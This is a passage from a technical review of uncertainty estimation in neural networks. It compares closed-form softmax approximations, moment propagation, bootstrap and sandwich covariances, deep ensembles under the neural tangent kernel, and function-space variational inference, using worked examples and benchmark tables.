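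A common multi-class version of MacKay's formula uses only the diagonal of the logit covariance, dividing each mean logit by its own √(1 + πv/8) before applying the softmax. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this formula for fine-tuned language models. In the example, it returns 0.71 in both cases, which is too low for the correlated logits and too high for the independent ones. It can also change the favoured class. Mean logits of 3 and 2, with variances of 10 and 0, become 1.35 and 2, so the formula favours the second class although the first has the higher average probability.

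*Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) derives this version and another that uses the variance of each logit difference. The second version gives 0.88 and 0.66, as it should.

Another closed form, which computes exp(μ + v/2) for each class and normalises, fails even when the logits are independent. Each term is the exact average of exp(f), but if all the logits have the same variance, the v/2 terms cancel and the result is the trained network's own prediction. In the example, this gives 0.88, while the correct average is 0.66. Mucsányi and colleagues found nearly equal logit variances in the Laplace models they trained for this formula, so it changed the models' predictions little.

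### Confident examples barely narrow the posterior

The sigmoid also affects the weight posterior, because the GGN scales each two-class example's contribution by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.0066 at p = 0.993, compared with 1 for a regression observation with unit noise, so about 150 such examples constrain the weights as much as one regression observation with the same Jacobian.

A logit variance of 25 can arise even in a classifier with a single weight, f(x) = w·x. Suppose it has five observations of class 1 at x = 1 and a prior precision α of 0.0067. The MAP weight is 5, where the gradient of the log-likelihood, 5(1 − p), equals the gradient of the prior penalty, αw. The posterior precision is 5p(1 − p) + α = 5 × 0.0066 + 0.0067 = 0.040, so the variance is 25. With the same inputs and prior, regression with unit noise would have a variance of 0.20.

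In a network that is nonlinear in its weights, such a wide posterior also makes the linearisation less reliable. The second-order term grows with the square of the weight variance, so if it adds 1% to the linearised variance at a weight variance of 0.20, it adds about 125% at 25.

The Gaussian itself is also poor here. It puts 16% of its probability on negative weights, which the five observations make very unlikely. Numerical integration over the exact posterior gives quite different results at x = 1:

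| Method | Mean probability | Variance of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian posterior, linearised sigmoid | 0.993 | 0.0011 |
| Gaussian posterior, exact integral | 0.827 | 0.095 |
| Exact posterior | 0.985 | 0.0023 |

The linearised sigmoid comes closer to the exact posterior than the integral does because its error happens to offset the Gaussian's excess width. This coincidence arises from evaluating the classifier at an input it has already fitted. If a prediction depends on a weight that the data do not affect at all, that weight's posterior is its Gaussian prior, so the integral is correct and the linearised sigmoid introduces an error.

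### Sampling logits or using a formula

The simplest way to get class probabilities from a linearised prediction is to draw logits from their Gaussian, apply the softmax to each draw and average the results. This takes much less computation than sampling weights, since each draw has one number per class and the network runs only once. It also preserves the correlations between logits.

The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of p divided by the square root of the number of draws. In the example with mean 5 and variance 25, this is 0.031 for 100 draws and 0.010 for 1,000, so the error of MacKay's approximation, 0.006, is smaller than the standard error with 1,000 draws.

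Mucsányi and colleagues measured that drawing 1,000 logit vectors added 6% to 8% to the running time of a ResNet-50 image classifier with 1,000 classes, depending on the batch size. They treated the logits as independent. Sampling with a full covariance first requires factorising a matrix, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of classes.

They also propose replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid or Φ for each class, followed by normalisation. MacKay's formula then applies to each class separately, although the average of a ratio is still not the ratio of the averages. To test the closed forms, they compared each with 10,000 draws on ImageNet, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

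| Output and closed form | Divergence from sampling |
|---|---|
| Φ for each class | 0.0057 |
| Sigmoid for each class | 0.0064 |
| Softmax, each logit divided separately | 0.033 |
| Softmax, Laplace bridge | 1.79 |

The Laplace bridge converts the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. Its error is too large for use with these models. The first two rows come from networks trained with a different loss, so they don't show that the formula would work as well on an existing softmax classifier.

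A formula can give well-calibrated probabilities even if it computes the average inaccurately. With a sigmoid for each class, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.0 percentage points for the closed form and 1.5 for sampling with 1,000 draws. Sampling estimates the average without bias, so the closed form's better calibration must come from an error that happens to offset another error in the model.

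### Carrying the variance through each layer

Moment propagation computes a mean and a variance for every unit, layer by layer, in a single pass. For a product of a weight w and an incoming activation a, assumed independent, the variance is

Var(wa) = Var(w)·Var(a) + E[w]²·Var(a) + Var(w)·E[a]²

J Σ Jᵀ omits the first term. For the two-weight network w1·w2·x at x = 1, with independent weights of mean 1 and variance 0.01, the full rule gives the exact output variance of 0.0201, while linearisation gives 0.02.

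The main weakness is the assumption that the weights are independent. With the correlated posterior from the single observation y = 1 at x = 1, the linearised variance was 0.010 and the sampled variance was 0.135. Ignoring the correlations and propagating only the individual weight variances gives 0.56.

Activation functions require a second rule. Li and colleagues linearise each one at its mean input, whereas moment matching computes the exact output mean and variance for a Gaussian input. For a ReLU unit whose input has mean −1 and variance 1, linearising gives an output of exactly 0 with no variance, while the exact mean is 0.083 and the exact variance 0.068. Li and colleagues cite a proof that linearising a ReLU gives the closest Gaussian in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event between two distributions. The unit outputs exactly 0 in 84% of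 cases, so a Gaussian with zero variance matches most of the distribution even though it omits the spread from the remaining cases.

Evidence is mixed on whether linearising or moment matching works better. On four sets of small greyscale images, Li and colleagues got a better negative log-likelihood by linearising (0.435 against 0.463 on Fashion-MNIST, for example). In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) found the reverse, as replacing exact moments with linearisation raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across six benchmarks. The disagreement may be due to the posteriors, since Li and colleagues used a Laplace posterior in that comparison and Wieczorek and colleagues used a variational one. Exact moments let a wide posterior shift the mean output, which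 hurts if the posterior covers weights that fit badly, whereas linearising keeps the trained network's mean.

Wieczorek and colleagues also changed the rule for normalisation layers, which divide activations by their spread across units. Li and colleagues compute that spread from the mean activations alone. The new rule adds the average variance of the activations, because random variation increases the spread. A scaling factor for each of several layers, fitted on held-out data, then corrects the accumulated error.

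The main test was how many inputs a classifier can answer, starting with its most confident predictions, while keeping its error rate below 1%:

| Method | Time, in single runs | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | BEiT-3, reasoning about photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights only | 0.9–1.0 | 23.7% | 52.8% | 17.1% |
| 2 weight samples | 2.0 | 22.2% | 54.2% | 19.9% |
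| 4 weight samples | 4.0 | 23.0% | 56.0% | 21.8% |
| Propagation, Li and colleagues | 2.1–2.6 | 23.3% | 51.3% | 14.4% |
| Propagation, Wieczorek and colleagues | 2.5–2.9 | 23.8% | 56.9% | 23.5% |

The new method has the best result in every column, though on ImageNet its lead over the mean weights is within the error. The comparison does not show that propagation beats sampling in general, because sampling used just four draws and only the propagation methods had fitted scaling factors.

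Wieczorek and colleagues attribute the older method's weak results to its single scaling factor, which they say cannot change how inputs rank by uncertainty. The factor does preserve the order of the variances, but it can change the order of the confidences. For example, a logit with mean 3 and variance 4 gives less average confidence than a logit of 2 with no variance, but quartering every variance reverses that order. In their tests, though, the factor behaved as they describe. It reduced the older method's average calibration gap from 5.2 to 2.8 points and left the share of answered inputs almost unchanged, at 25.7% compared with 25.9% without it.

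Even exact means and variances may not be enough, because the output may not be Gaussian. Thompson and colleagues computed the full output distribution for one layer of ReLU units with random, independent weights, followed by fixed output weights. They used characteristic functions, which are Fourier transforms of probability densities. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions. On a regression task with layers of 128 units, the output distribution from an established moment-propagation method differed from the sampled distribution by 0.017 in total variation on average, but by 0.064 at the worst input.

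In a second experiment, the training data came from a sine curve with the middle removed. Two moment-propagation methods agreed with sampling where data remained but underestimated the uncertainty in the gap. These experiments used regression, but the logits of a classifier with the same kind of layer would have the same non-Gaussian tails, and those tails affect the average probability.

### Which quantity to report

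| Use | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Choosing a class, weighing costs, computing the negative log-likelihood | Mean probability of each class |
| Deciding which predictions to withhold | Largest mean probability |
| Choosing an input to label, flagging unfamiliar inputs | Variance of the probabilities, or mutual information |
| Comparing linearised and sampled networks | Means and covariance of the logit differences |

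Mutual information extends the split of the label variance to any number of classes. Entropy measures how unpredictable the label is, and mutual information is the entropy of the mean probabilities minus the average entropy of each draw's probabilities. For the logit with mean 5 and variance 25, the entropy of the mean probabilities is 0.46, of which 0.16 is aleatoric and 0.30 is mutual information.

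The choice of score may matter little for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well several scores separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from slightly corrupted ones. For their Laplace model with sigmoids, the AUROC was 0.639 for mutual information and 0.635 for the entropy of the mean probabilities. For two other models, the average entropy separated the photographs best, although it is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. Slight corruption makes an image harder to classify as well as less familiar, so we can't tell from this test which score best measures epistemic uncertainty.

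## Variance across retrained networks

The variances of logits and probabilities discussed so far are all computed from a weight posterior, which describes the weights that are plausible given one fixed dataset. Variance across retrained networks comes from changing the data or the starting weights, yet researchers often treat it as the correct answer that the posterior should reproduce.

### One observation and one weight

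The variance across retrained networks can differ from the posterior variance even if the model is linear and every distribution is Gaussian. Suppose y = w + noise, with noise variance 1, prior variance 1 for w, and a single observation. The prior and the observation each contribute a precision of 1, so the posterior variance of w is 1/2. Training with the matching weight decay gives the estimate y/2. If w stays fixed and the model is retrained on a new measurement, y has variance 1, so the estimate has variance 1/4.

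| What varies | Variance |
|---|---|
| The weight, given the observation (posterior) | 0.50 |
| The observation, with w fixed | 0.25 |
| The observation, with w fixed and no weight decay | 1.00 |
| The starting weight, with the observation fixed | 0 |

As with the straight line, the posterior variance is larger than the variance over repeated data because it includes the squared bias from weight decay, averaged over the prior. If w is 2, for example, the estimates average 1.

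With n observations, the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1) and the variance over repeated data is n/(n + 1)². The ratio of the second to the first is n/(n + 1), which rises from 0.5 for one observation to 0.99 for a hundred. In a larger linear model, the ratio along each principal direction is λ/(λ + α), where λ is the GGN's eigenvalue. This ratio is close to 1 where the data determine the weights well and zero in a training-null direction.

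Retraining can reproduce the posterior if each run also includes randomness from the prior. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) describes a method from Osband and colleagues that adds fresh noise to the targets and penalises the weights' distance from a random draw from the prior instead of from zero. In the example, each run returns (y + ε + w₀)/2, where the added noise ε and the prior draw w₀ both have variance 1. The variance over runs is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, which equals the posterior variance. Half of it comes from w₀, which ordinary retraining on new data leaves out.

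### Resampling the data

New datasets are rarely available, so the bootstrap simulates them by drawing N examples with replacement from the N training examples, training a network on the draw and repeating this many times. If the training data resemble the population they came from, the spread over these draws generally approximates the spread over new datasets well, according to *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*. Franke and Neumann, in *Bootstrapping Neural Networks*, prove consistency results for the bootstrap distribution of a network's parameter estimates. Meng and Li (2025), in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*, instead use an ensemble of networks fitted to subsamples.

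The approximation is poor for very small datasets. For the average of N observations, the expected bootstrap variance is (N − 1)/N times the true variance. With one observation it is zero, because every resample contains only that observation.

Overfitting also distorts the variance across runs at the training inputs. The chance that a draw misses a given example is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N. A network that fits every target exactly, including the noise, therefore returns the same value at a training input in about 63% of the runs, whereas with new noise its output there would vary from run to run. In *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, Heskes (1996) limits overfitting by stopping each run when the error on the missed examples starts to rise. Heskes also estimates the noise variance from examples outside the training draw, because overfitting makes the residuals on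 the training examples too small.

### The sandwich covariance

A linear approximation can also give the variance over new data, without any retraining. At the trained weights, the gradient of the loss is zero. A new dataset changes the gradient there by some random amount Δ, and to first order the weights move by −H⁻¹Δ to bring it back to zero. The covariance of the trained weights is therefore

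H⁻¹ Cov(Δ) H⁻¹

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because the inverse Hessian appears on both sides of the gradient covariance. The usual estimate of the gradient covariance is ∑ gₙgₙᵀ, where gₙ is the gradient from training example n. In regression, gₙ is proportional to the residual times the Jacobian, so examples with larger residuals contribute more to the sum.

If the model is correct and the noise has the same known variance everywhere, the middle matrix of the sandwich equals the GGN on average, and the sandwich becomes Nodet and George's formula, Σ GGN Σ. In the example with one observation, this formula gives 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4.

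The sandwich estimator is appealing mainly because it allows for uneven noise and for models that cannot represent the true function. Rivals and Personnaz (2004), in *No Free Lunch with the Sandwich*, show that the second advantage depends on how the experimenter chose the inputs. In their example, the true value is 1 at every input, the noise variance is 1, and the model is a line through the origin, f = wx. The inputs are fixed, evenly spaced and symmetric about zero, with a variance of about 1.

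| Number of observations N | N × true variance of w | N × average sandwich estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The factor of two remains with more data. The best line is flat and misses the true function by 1 at every input. The sandwich estimate includes these misses as noise because they are part of the residuals. With fixed inputs, however, the misses at positive and negative inputs cancel identically in every dataset and do not change the slope. If the inputs were random, the balance between positive and negative inputs would vary, the slope would vary with it, and the sandwich estimate of 2 would be correct.

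Rivals and Personnaz found the same pattern with a single tanh unit fitted to 100 observations of a function with a bump that the unit cannot reproduce. They measured the true variance by retraining on 10,000 new datasets. With random inputs, the average sandwich estimate was very close to the true variance, but individual estimates were unreliable, with a standard deviation almost twice their mean. With fixed inputs, even the average was far from the true variance. When the model was correct but had only 10 observations, the sandwich estimate was clearly too low, while the simpler formula without the squared residuals did not underestimate the variance.

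### Random starts

A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed and trains several networks from different random starting weights. A linearised network shows what its spread measures. This time the linearisation is around the starting weights θ₀, which give the function f₀:

f(x) = f₀(x) + J(x)(θ − θ₀)

Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights only along combinations of the training Jacobians, so the total change is J_Nᵀc for some vector c. If there is no weight decay and training continues until the network fits every target, then K_NN c = y − f₀(X). Here K = JJᵀ is the empirical NTK at the starting weights, and f₀(X) contains the initial outputs at the training inputs. Solving for c gives

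f(x) = f₀(x) + K∗N K_NN⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Each network starts with a random function, and training adds the correction needed to fit the data. At a training input, the correction cancels the random function, so all members of the ensemble agree. They agree even if the targets are noisy, as in the last row of the first table.

If K is the same for every start and f₀ is a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel k, the variance of the ensemble at x is

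k∗∗ − 2 K∗N K_NN⁻¹ k_N∗ + K∗N K_NN⁻¹ k_NN K_NN⁻¹ K_N∗

When k = cK for some constant c, the last two terms combine, and the result is c(K∗∗ − K∗N K_NN⁻¹ K_N∗). This is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with prior kernel cK and noise-free observations.

A model that is linear in its weights meets this condition if its starting weights are independent and have equal variance. For example, if the line w₀ + w₁x is fitted to one observation at x = 1 and the starting weights have variance s², the ensemble variance at x = 3 is s²(10 − 4²/2) = 2s². When s² = 1, the ensemble variance is 2, which is the exact posterior variance under a prior variance of 1 and no noise. When s² = 0.01, the ensemble variance is 0.02. The variance of the starting weights therefore acts as a prior variance, although practitioners usually choose it to make training stable.

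### Why ordinary initialisation gives no posterior

In very wide networks, the initial function is close to a draw from a Gaussian process, and the NTK is nearly the same for every random initialisation. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) prove in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that such networks follow their linearised versions throughout training, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the width. They trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units each on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs closely matched the formula for the linearised networks, but the variance differed noticeably from that of exact Bayesian inference.

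This is because k and K usually have different shapes. He et al. split the NTK into one part from the final layer and another from all earlier layers. In the wide limit, the final layer's part equals k, so the initial function lacks the variance from the earlier layers.

For example, suppose the initial outputs at one training input and one new input each have variance 1, with covariance 0.8. Suppose also that the earlier layers add 1 to each diagonal entry of the NTK and 0.4 to the entry between the two inputs. The NTK then has 2 on its diagonal and 1.2 off it. After training on a noiseless observation, the variances at the new input are

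| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Training only the final layer | 0.36 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.40 |
| Gaussian process posterior with the NTK as its prior | 1.28 |

Halving the NTK, so that its prior variance matches that of the initial function, still gives 0.64 rather than 0.40. He and colleagues prove that the three variances always come in this order in the wide limit. Lee and colleagues identify two exceptions in which the ensemble does give a posterior. The first is when only the final layer is trained. The second is when the network has identity activations and no biases, because k and K are then proportional. The two-weight network w1·w2·x is an example. If both weights start with mean 0 and variance 1, then k = x·x′ and the average NTK is 2x·x′.

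To supply the missing variance, He and colleagues add a fixed random function to each network before training. The function is the initial Jacobian multiplied by a random weight vector whose final-layer entries are zero. In the example, this raises the initial variance from 1 to 2 and the ensemble variance to 1.28. In a test on 20 points from a noisy curve, only the modified ensemble matched the variance of the NTK posterior, and the others had too little variance away from the data.

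The modification had mixed results on larger tasks. On a combination of handwritten digits and pictures of letters, the modified ensembles of ten networks had an error rate more than 15 percentage points lower among predictions with confidence above 0.6, but their accuracy on the digits was about 0.2 points lower. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and also tested on house numbers, the modification made no clear difference.

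In networks of ordinary width, the Jacobian also varies between starts. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate this variation from that of the initial function. To remove the initial function, they subtract it from the network's output. To remove the variation in the Jacobian, they start every network from the same weights and add a different fixed random function to each. They trained ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured how well the variance detected unfamiliar ones:

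| What differs between the networks | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, photographs of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial function and Jacobian | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Jacobian only | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Initial function only | 0.51 | 0.76 |

All three rows use the same data and architecture, so the ranking of unfamiliar inputs depends on how the networks start. These networks were only 31% to 40% accurate, but how the starting points were varied also affected detection in a much stronger residual network trained on all of CIFAR-10.

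Weight decay makes the ensemble variance depend on training time. In a linear model, it eventually removes the effect of the starting weights, but this can take a long time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, gradient descent shrinks a training-null component by a factor of 0.99999 per step. After 10,000 steps, about 90% of the component remains, and the variance in that direction is about 82% of its initial value. After a million steps, both are nearly zero. This decline does not change the training predictions.

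### Separate solutions

A real network's loss can have many minima, and different starts can lead to different ones. The initialisation formula does not include this, and neither does a Gaussian around one minimum. Consider a model with a single weight:

f(x) = w² + w(x − 1)

At x = 1 the output is w², so an observation of 1 there fits both w = 1 and w = −1. These two solutions predict 3 and −1 at x = 3. With noise variance 0.01 and α = 1, the exact posterior puts half its probability around each solution, so the predictive variance at x = 3 is about 4. The Laplace approximation centered at w = 1 gives a variance of 0.04 there because it covers only the region near that solution.

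Retraining from starting weights with mean 0 finds each solution half the time and also gives a variance of about 4. But with starting weights of mean 1 and variance 1, only 16% of the runs reach the negative solution, and the variance drops to 2.1. How often training reaches a solution need not equal that solution's posterior probability.

Researchers disagree about what this means for deep ensembles, but the two positions that He and colleagues cite are compatible. Fort and colleagues attribute the strong results of ensembles to their exploration of different kinds of solution, while Wilson and Izmailov argue that ensembles approximate the Bayesian predictive distribution. In the example, an ensemble with starting weights centred on zero approximates the posterior far better than the local Gaussian does because it finds both solutions.

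### Comparing the delta method with the bootstrap

*A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models* (Tibshirani, 1996) compared standard errors from a Hessian-based delta method, the sandwich estimator and several bootstraps on a number of examples. The bootstraps performed best, partly because they captured the variability from the starting weights. Neither the delta method nor the sandwich estimator includes this variability, so the bootstraps' better performance does not by itself show that the other two misestimated the variance from the data.

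In a study of New York Stock Exchange data, LeBaron and Weigend found that results varied significantly more across different splits of the data than across different architectures and starting weights. Their splits also changed the test set, which adds variation unrelated to the trained network.

In *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap*, Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison on two convolutional networks, one with 93,322 weights for MNIST and one with 122,570 for CIFAR-10. They trained 100 bootstrap networks on each dataset and computed the standard deviation, across networks, of each class probability for each test image. They computed the same standard deviations with the delta method, using the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix. They repeated the delta calculation on 16 networks to see how much a single network's estimate depends on its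 initialization.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation between the methods | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Scale of the delta method | Too high | Too low |
| Time for 50 bootstrap networks | 4 h 9 min | 7 h 38 min |
| Time for the delta method | 54 min | 1 h 19 min |

The squared correlations are for the first of the 16 networks. Nilsen and colleagues also ran the bootstrap with the same starting weights for every network. Random starts gave larger standard deviations and a slightly higher correlation with the delta method. On CIFAR-10, the agreement varied considerably among the 16 networks, which they attribute to different minima that the delta method cannot account for.

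Missing minima would make the delta method's variance estimates too low, as they are on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the estimates are too high, which may be due to the prior. The delta covariance includes the prior variance in directions that the data do not determine, whereas bootstrap training with weight decay pulls the weights towards zero in those directions.

### Strong correlation with the wrong scale

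Multiplying one variable by a positive constant does not change its correlation with another. If every standard deviation from the delta method were exactly half the correct value, the squared correlation would be 1, but intervals meant to cover 95% would cover only 67%. The method would still rank inputs perfectly by uncertainty. A single factor fitted on separate data could correct the standard deviations, but Nilsen and colleagues' results show that this factor must change from one task to another.

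Part of the correlation probably also comes from using class probabilities as the output. Because the softmax is nearly flat at confident predictions, both methods tend to give small standard deviations there. Even a method that gave every logit the same variance would therefore correlate with the bootstrap. Comparing the standard deviations of logit differences would be a stricter test.

### Retraining linearised copies

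Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, combine retraining with linearisation. Their method

1. linearises a trained network around its weights,
2. adds Gaussian noise with variance γ² to every weight,
3. trains the linearised copy from there on the original data, and
4. repeats the last two steps to obtain an ensemble.

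The initialisation formula applies to each copy. The noise has the same variance for every weight, so the initial functions have kernel γ²K and automatically meet the condition that ordinary initialisation fails. If the copies fit the data exactly under squared error, their variance is

γ²(K∗∗ − K∗N K_NN⁻¹ K_N∗)

Training removes the part of the noise that changes the training predictions and leaves the rest. The resulting variance is the same as that from keeping only the training-null directions, with γ² in place of 1/α. γ acts as a prior standard deviation, although Wilson and colleagues describe the method as free of artificial priors. Because the variance is proportional to γ², γ can be changed after training without new runs.

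They tested the method on regression datasets against deep ensembles and linearised Laplace:

| Dataset | Method | Root-mean-square error | Negative log-likelihood | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | Linearised copies | 0.047 | −2.40 | 0.15 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.218 | −1.65 | 102 |
| | Linearised Laplace | 0.048 | −2.48 | 0.27 |
| Robot arm | Linearised copies | 0.252 | −0.80 | 0.26 |
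| | Deep ensemble | 0.252 | −0.91 | 74 |
| | Linearised Laplace | 0.260 | −0.78 | 12 |
| Protein structure | Linearised copies | 0.623 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.741 | 0.20 | 1,015 |
| | Linearised Laplace, KFAC | 0.640 | 0.46 | 9.5 |

The linearised copies are much faster once the original network is trained. However, the likelihoods reflect more than the quality of the variance. On the energy data, the ensemble's predictions had more than four times the error, and its networks used a different loss that also estimates the noise at each input. The robot-arm data allow a fairer comparison because the errors are equal, and the ensemble had the better likelihood on those data.

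For image classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.904 for the linearised copies, 0.876 for a deep ensemble and 0.841 for linearised Laplace. On MNIST, the linearised copies and the ensemble scored nearly the same, at 0.930 and 0.932, and linearised Laplace scored 0.888. The Laplace method covered only the last layer and used KFAC, so its lower scores do not show that the full version would be worse. The Gaussian process theory does not cover the cross-entropy loss common in classification. The linearised copies all stay within one linearised model, so they cannot reach the separate solutions that an ensemble can find.

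### Ensembles as a yardstick

Deep ensembles have a good practical record. He et al. cite tests by Ovadia et al. (2019) in which ensembles outperformed existing Bayesian neural networks in uncertainty estimation and robustness to unfamiliar data. This is a good reason to compare other methods with ensembles on held-out data, but it does not make an ensemble's variance the correct value for those methods to match.

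A numerical comparison is meaningful only if both methods average over the same randomness. In a linear model with equal Gaussian noise, the matching pairs are

| What changes between training runs | Formula for the output variance |
|---|---|
| Noise in the targets, with fixed inputs | J Σ GGN Σ Jᵀ |
| Whole datasets, with random inputs | Sandwich with squared residuals |
| Starting weights only, with an exact fit and no weight decay | Initialisation formula |
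| Noise in the targets and a draw from the prior | J Σ Jᵀ |

A standard deep ensemble is in the third row and linearised Laplace is in the fourth. Their uncertainty estimates may differ because of curvature or separate solutions, but equally because the ensemble does not account for observation noise or because its starting variance differs from the prior's.

The precision of the variance estimate also depends on the number of networks. For Gaussian outputs, a variance estimated from M networks has a relative standard error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is 71% for five networks, 47% for ten and 14% for a hundred. Five networks are therefore too few to tell reliably whether another method's variance at a single input is wrong by a factor of two.

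## Methods that define uncertainty on functions directly

Prior precision, weight decay and the variance of the initial weights all affect the error bars far from the data, but none of them specifies how the function should behave there. Some methods therefore put the prior on functions. They still train a network, but they compare its outputs with the prior, without constraining the weights directly.

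### What a weight prior implies about the function

Independent Gaussian weights imply a prior on functions that depends on the architecture. Take a ReLU network with one input and no output bias, and give every weight and hidden bias a prior variance of 1. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit then adds (1 + x²)/2 to the variance of the output. At x = 0, three architectures give very different results:

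| Hidden layers | Prior variance of the output at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| One, with 50 units | 25 |
| One, with 5,000 units | 2,500 |
| Two, with 50 units each | 650 |

Dividing the weight variances by the width of the layer stops the variance of the network's outputs from growing with width, but the smoothness of the functions still depends on the depth and the activation function.

The kernel of a Gaussian process prior sets properties of the functions, such as smoothness and periodicity. The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), produces smooth functions that vary over a distance of about ℓ. With ℓ = 1, the correlation between f(0) and f(1) is 0.61, and between f(0) and f(3) it is 0.01. Under the periodic kernel, exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p)/ℓ²), function values at inputs exactly one period p apart have a correlation of 1. Adding the two kernels produces functions with a repeating pattern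 and smooth departures from it.

*Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) adjusts the activation functions of a wide network with one hidden layer until its weight prior produces the desired prior on functions. Other methods leave the network unchanged and put the function prior into the training objective.

### Functional variational inference

In ordinary variational inference, the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the weight distribution q and the weight prior. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, replace both weight distributions in the divergence with distributions over functions, and maximise

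E_q[log p(D | f)] − KL(q(f) ‖ p(f))

The functions in q(f) still come from a network with independent Gaussian weights, but those weights have no prior of their own.

A distribution over functions has no ordinary density, so the divergence needs another definition. Sun and colleagues prove that it equals the supremum, over all finite sets of inputs, of the divergence between the two distributions' values there. They first tried searching for the set with the largest divergence during training, but this generalised poorly. That set tends to lie near the training data, so nothing enforces the prior elsewhere. Their final method draws a new set at each step, combining training inputs with random points from the region where predictions will be needed. Later work calls such inputs context points.

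The distribution of a network's outputs at these points has no density formula either, so they estimate the gradient of the log density from samples. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) still describes the lack of densities for function priors that come from networks or simulators as a central difficulty.

Sun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five layers of 500 units on 20 noisy observations of 2 sin(4x). With a periodic prior, the network continued the wave beyond the data and closely matched an exact Gaussian process, though with slightly less uncertainty. Nothing in the architecture is periodic, so the repetition must come from the prior. Variational inference with an ordinary weight prior did not fit the training data.

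The function prior also made the results less sensitive to network size. In one benchmark, a program repeatedly picks an option and gets only that option's reward as feedback. Random choice has a regret of 100 on this benchmark. Enlarging one hidden layer from 50 to 500 units raised the average regret of weight-space variational inference from 52.7 to 66.2, while the functional method's average regret changed from 41.9 to 41.3.

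### An infinite divergence

Sun and colleagues warned that the divergence in their objective might be infinite. Burt, Ober and colleagues proved in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) that it is infinite for the usual networks whenever the prior is a non-degenerate Gaussian process, meaning one whose functions can vary in infinitely many independent directions.

The straight line w0 + w1·x shows why. Its values at −1, 0 and 1 always satisfy

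f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) = 0

Under the squared-exponential prior with ℓ = 1, this combination has a variance of 1.42. If q gives it r times the prior variance and both means are zero, the divergence is at least

½(r − 1 − ln r)

which is 1.8 for r = 0.01 and 4.1 for r = 0.0001. For the line, r = 0 and the divergence is infinite. A network with P weights has the same problem at more than P inputs, because its outputs can only reach a surface with P dimensions at most.

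An objective that is infinite for every q cannot be used to rank the candidates. An approximation can still be good when its divergence is infinite. As Burt and colleagues note, models with finitely many weights can approximate Gaussian processes well.

Restricting the comparison to a few context points can make the divergence finite, as with two points for the line, but the objective then depends on the number of points. Burt and colleagues tested this on linear regression, where the posterior is known and a correct method must recover it. Every version that used a finite set of inputs overfitted to some extent, because a finite set underestimates the divergence. Drawing new random points at each step worked best, and estimating the density gradients from samples generally made the results worse.

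### Keeping the divergence finite

The divergence stays finite if the prior and q use the same architecture. Both are then defined by distributions over the same weights, and applying the same map from weights to functions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. However, Burt and colleagues found that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a difference in width is enough to make the divergence infinite.

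Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use this result with a Gaussian weight prior. To compute the divergence, they linearise the network around the mean weights of each distribution, which makes its outputs at the context points Gaussian. They make predictions with sampled weights in the original network, not the linearised one, which is less risky here than with a Laplace posterior because the objective is variational.

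They tested two kinds of context points, single-colour images and real images from a related dataset (handwritten Japanese characters for Fashion-MNIST and photographs of other objects for CIFAR-10). The AUROC columns show how well each method separated clothing from handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 images from house numbers:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Digits, AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | House numbers, AUROC |
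|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 91.7% | 0.870 | 93.2% | 0.947 |
| Functional, single-colour images | 93.1% | 0.962 | 93.4% | 0.948 |
| Functional, real images | 93.5% | 0.998 | 93.6% | 0.981 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.5% | 0.892 | 95.1% | 0.980 |

On CIFAR-10, the functional objective hardly improved detection until the context points were real photographs. Those photographs are examples of images on which the network should be uncertain, and the other methods had no such examples.

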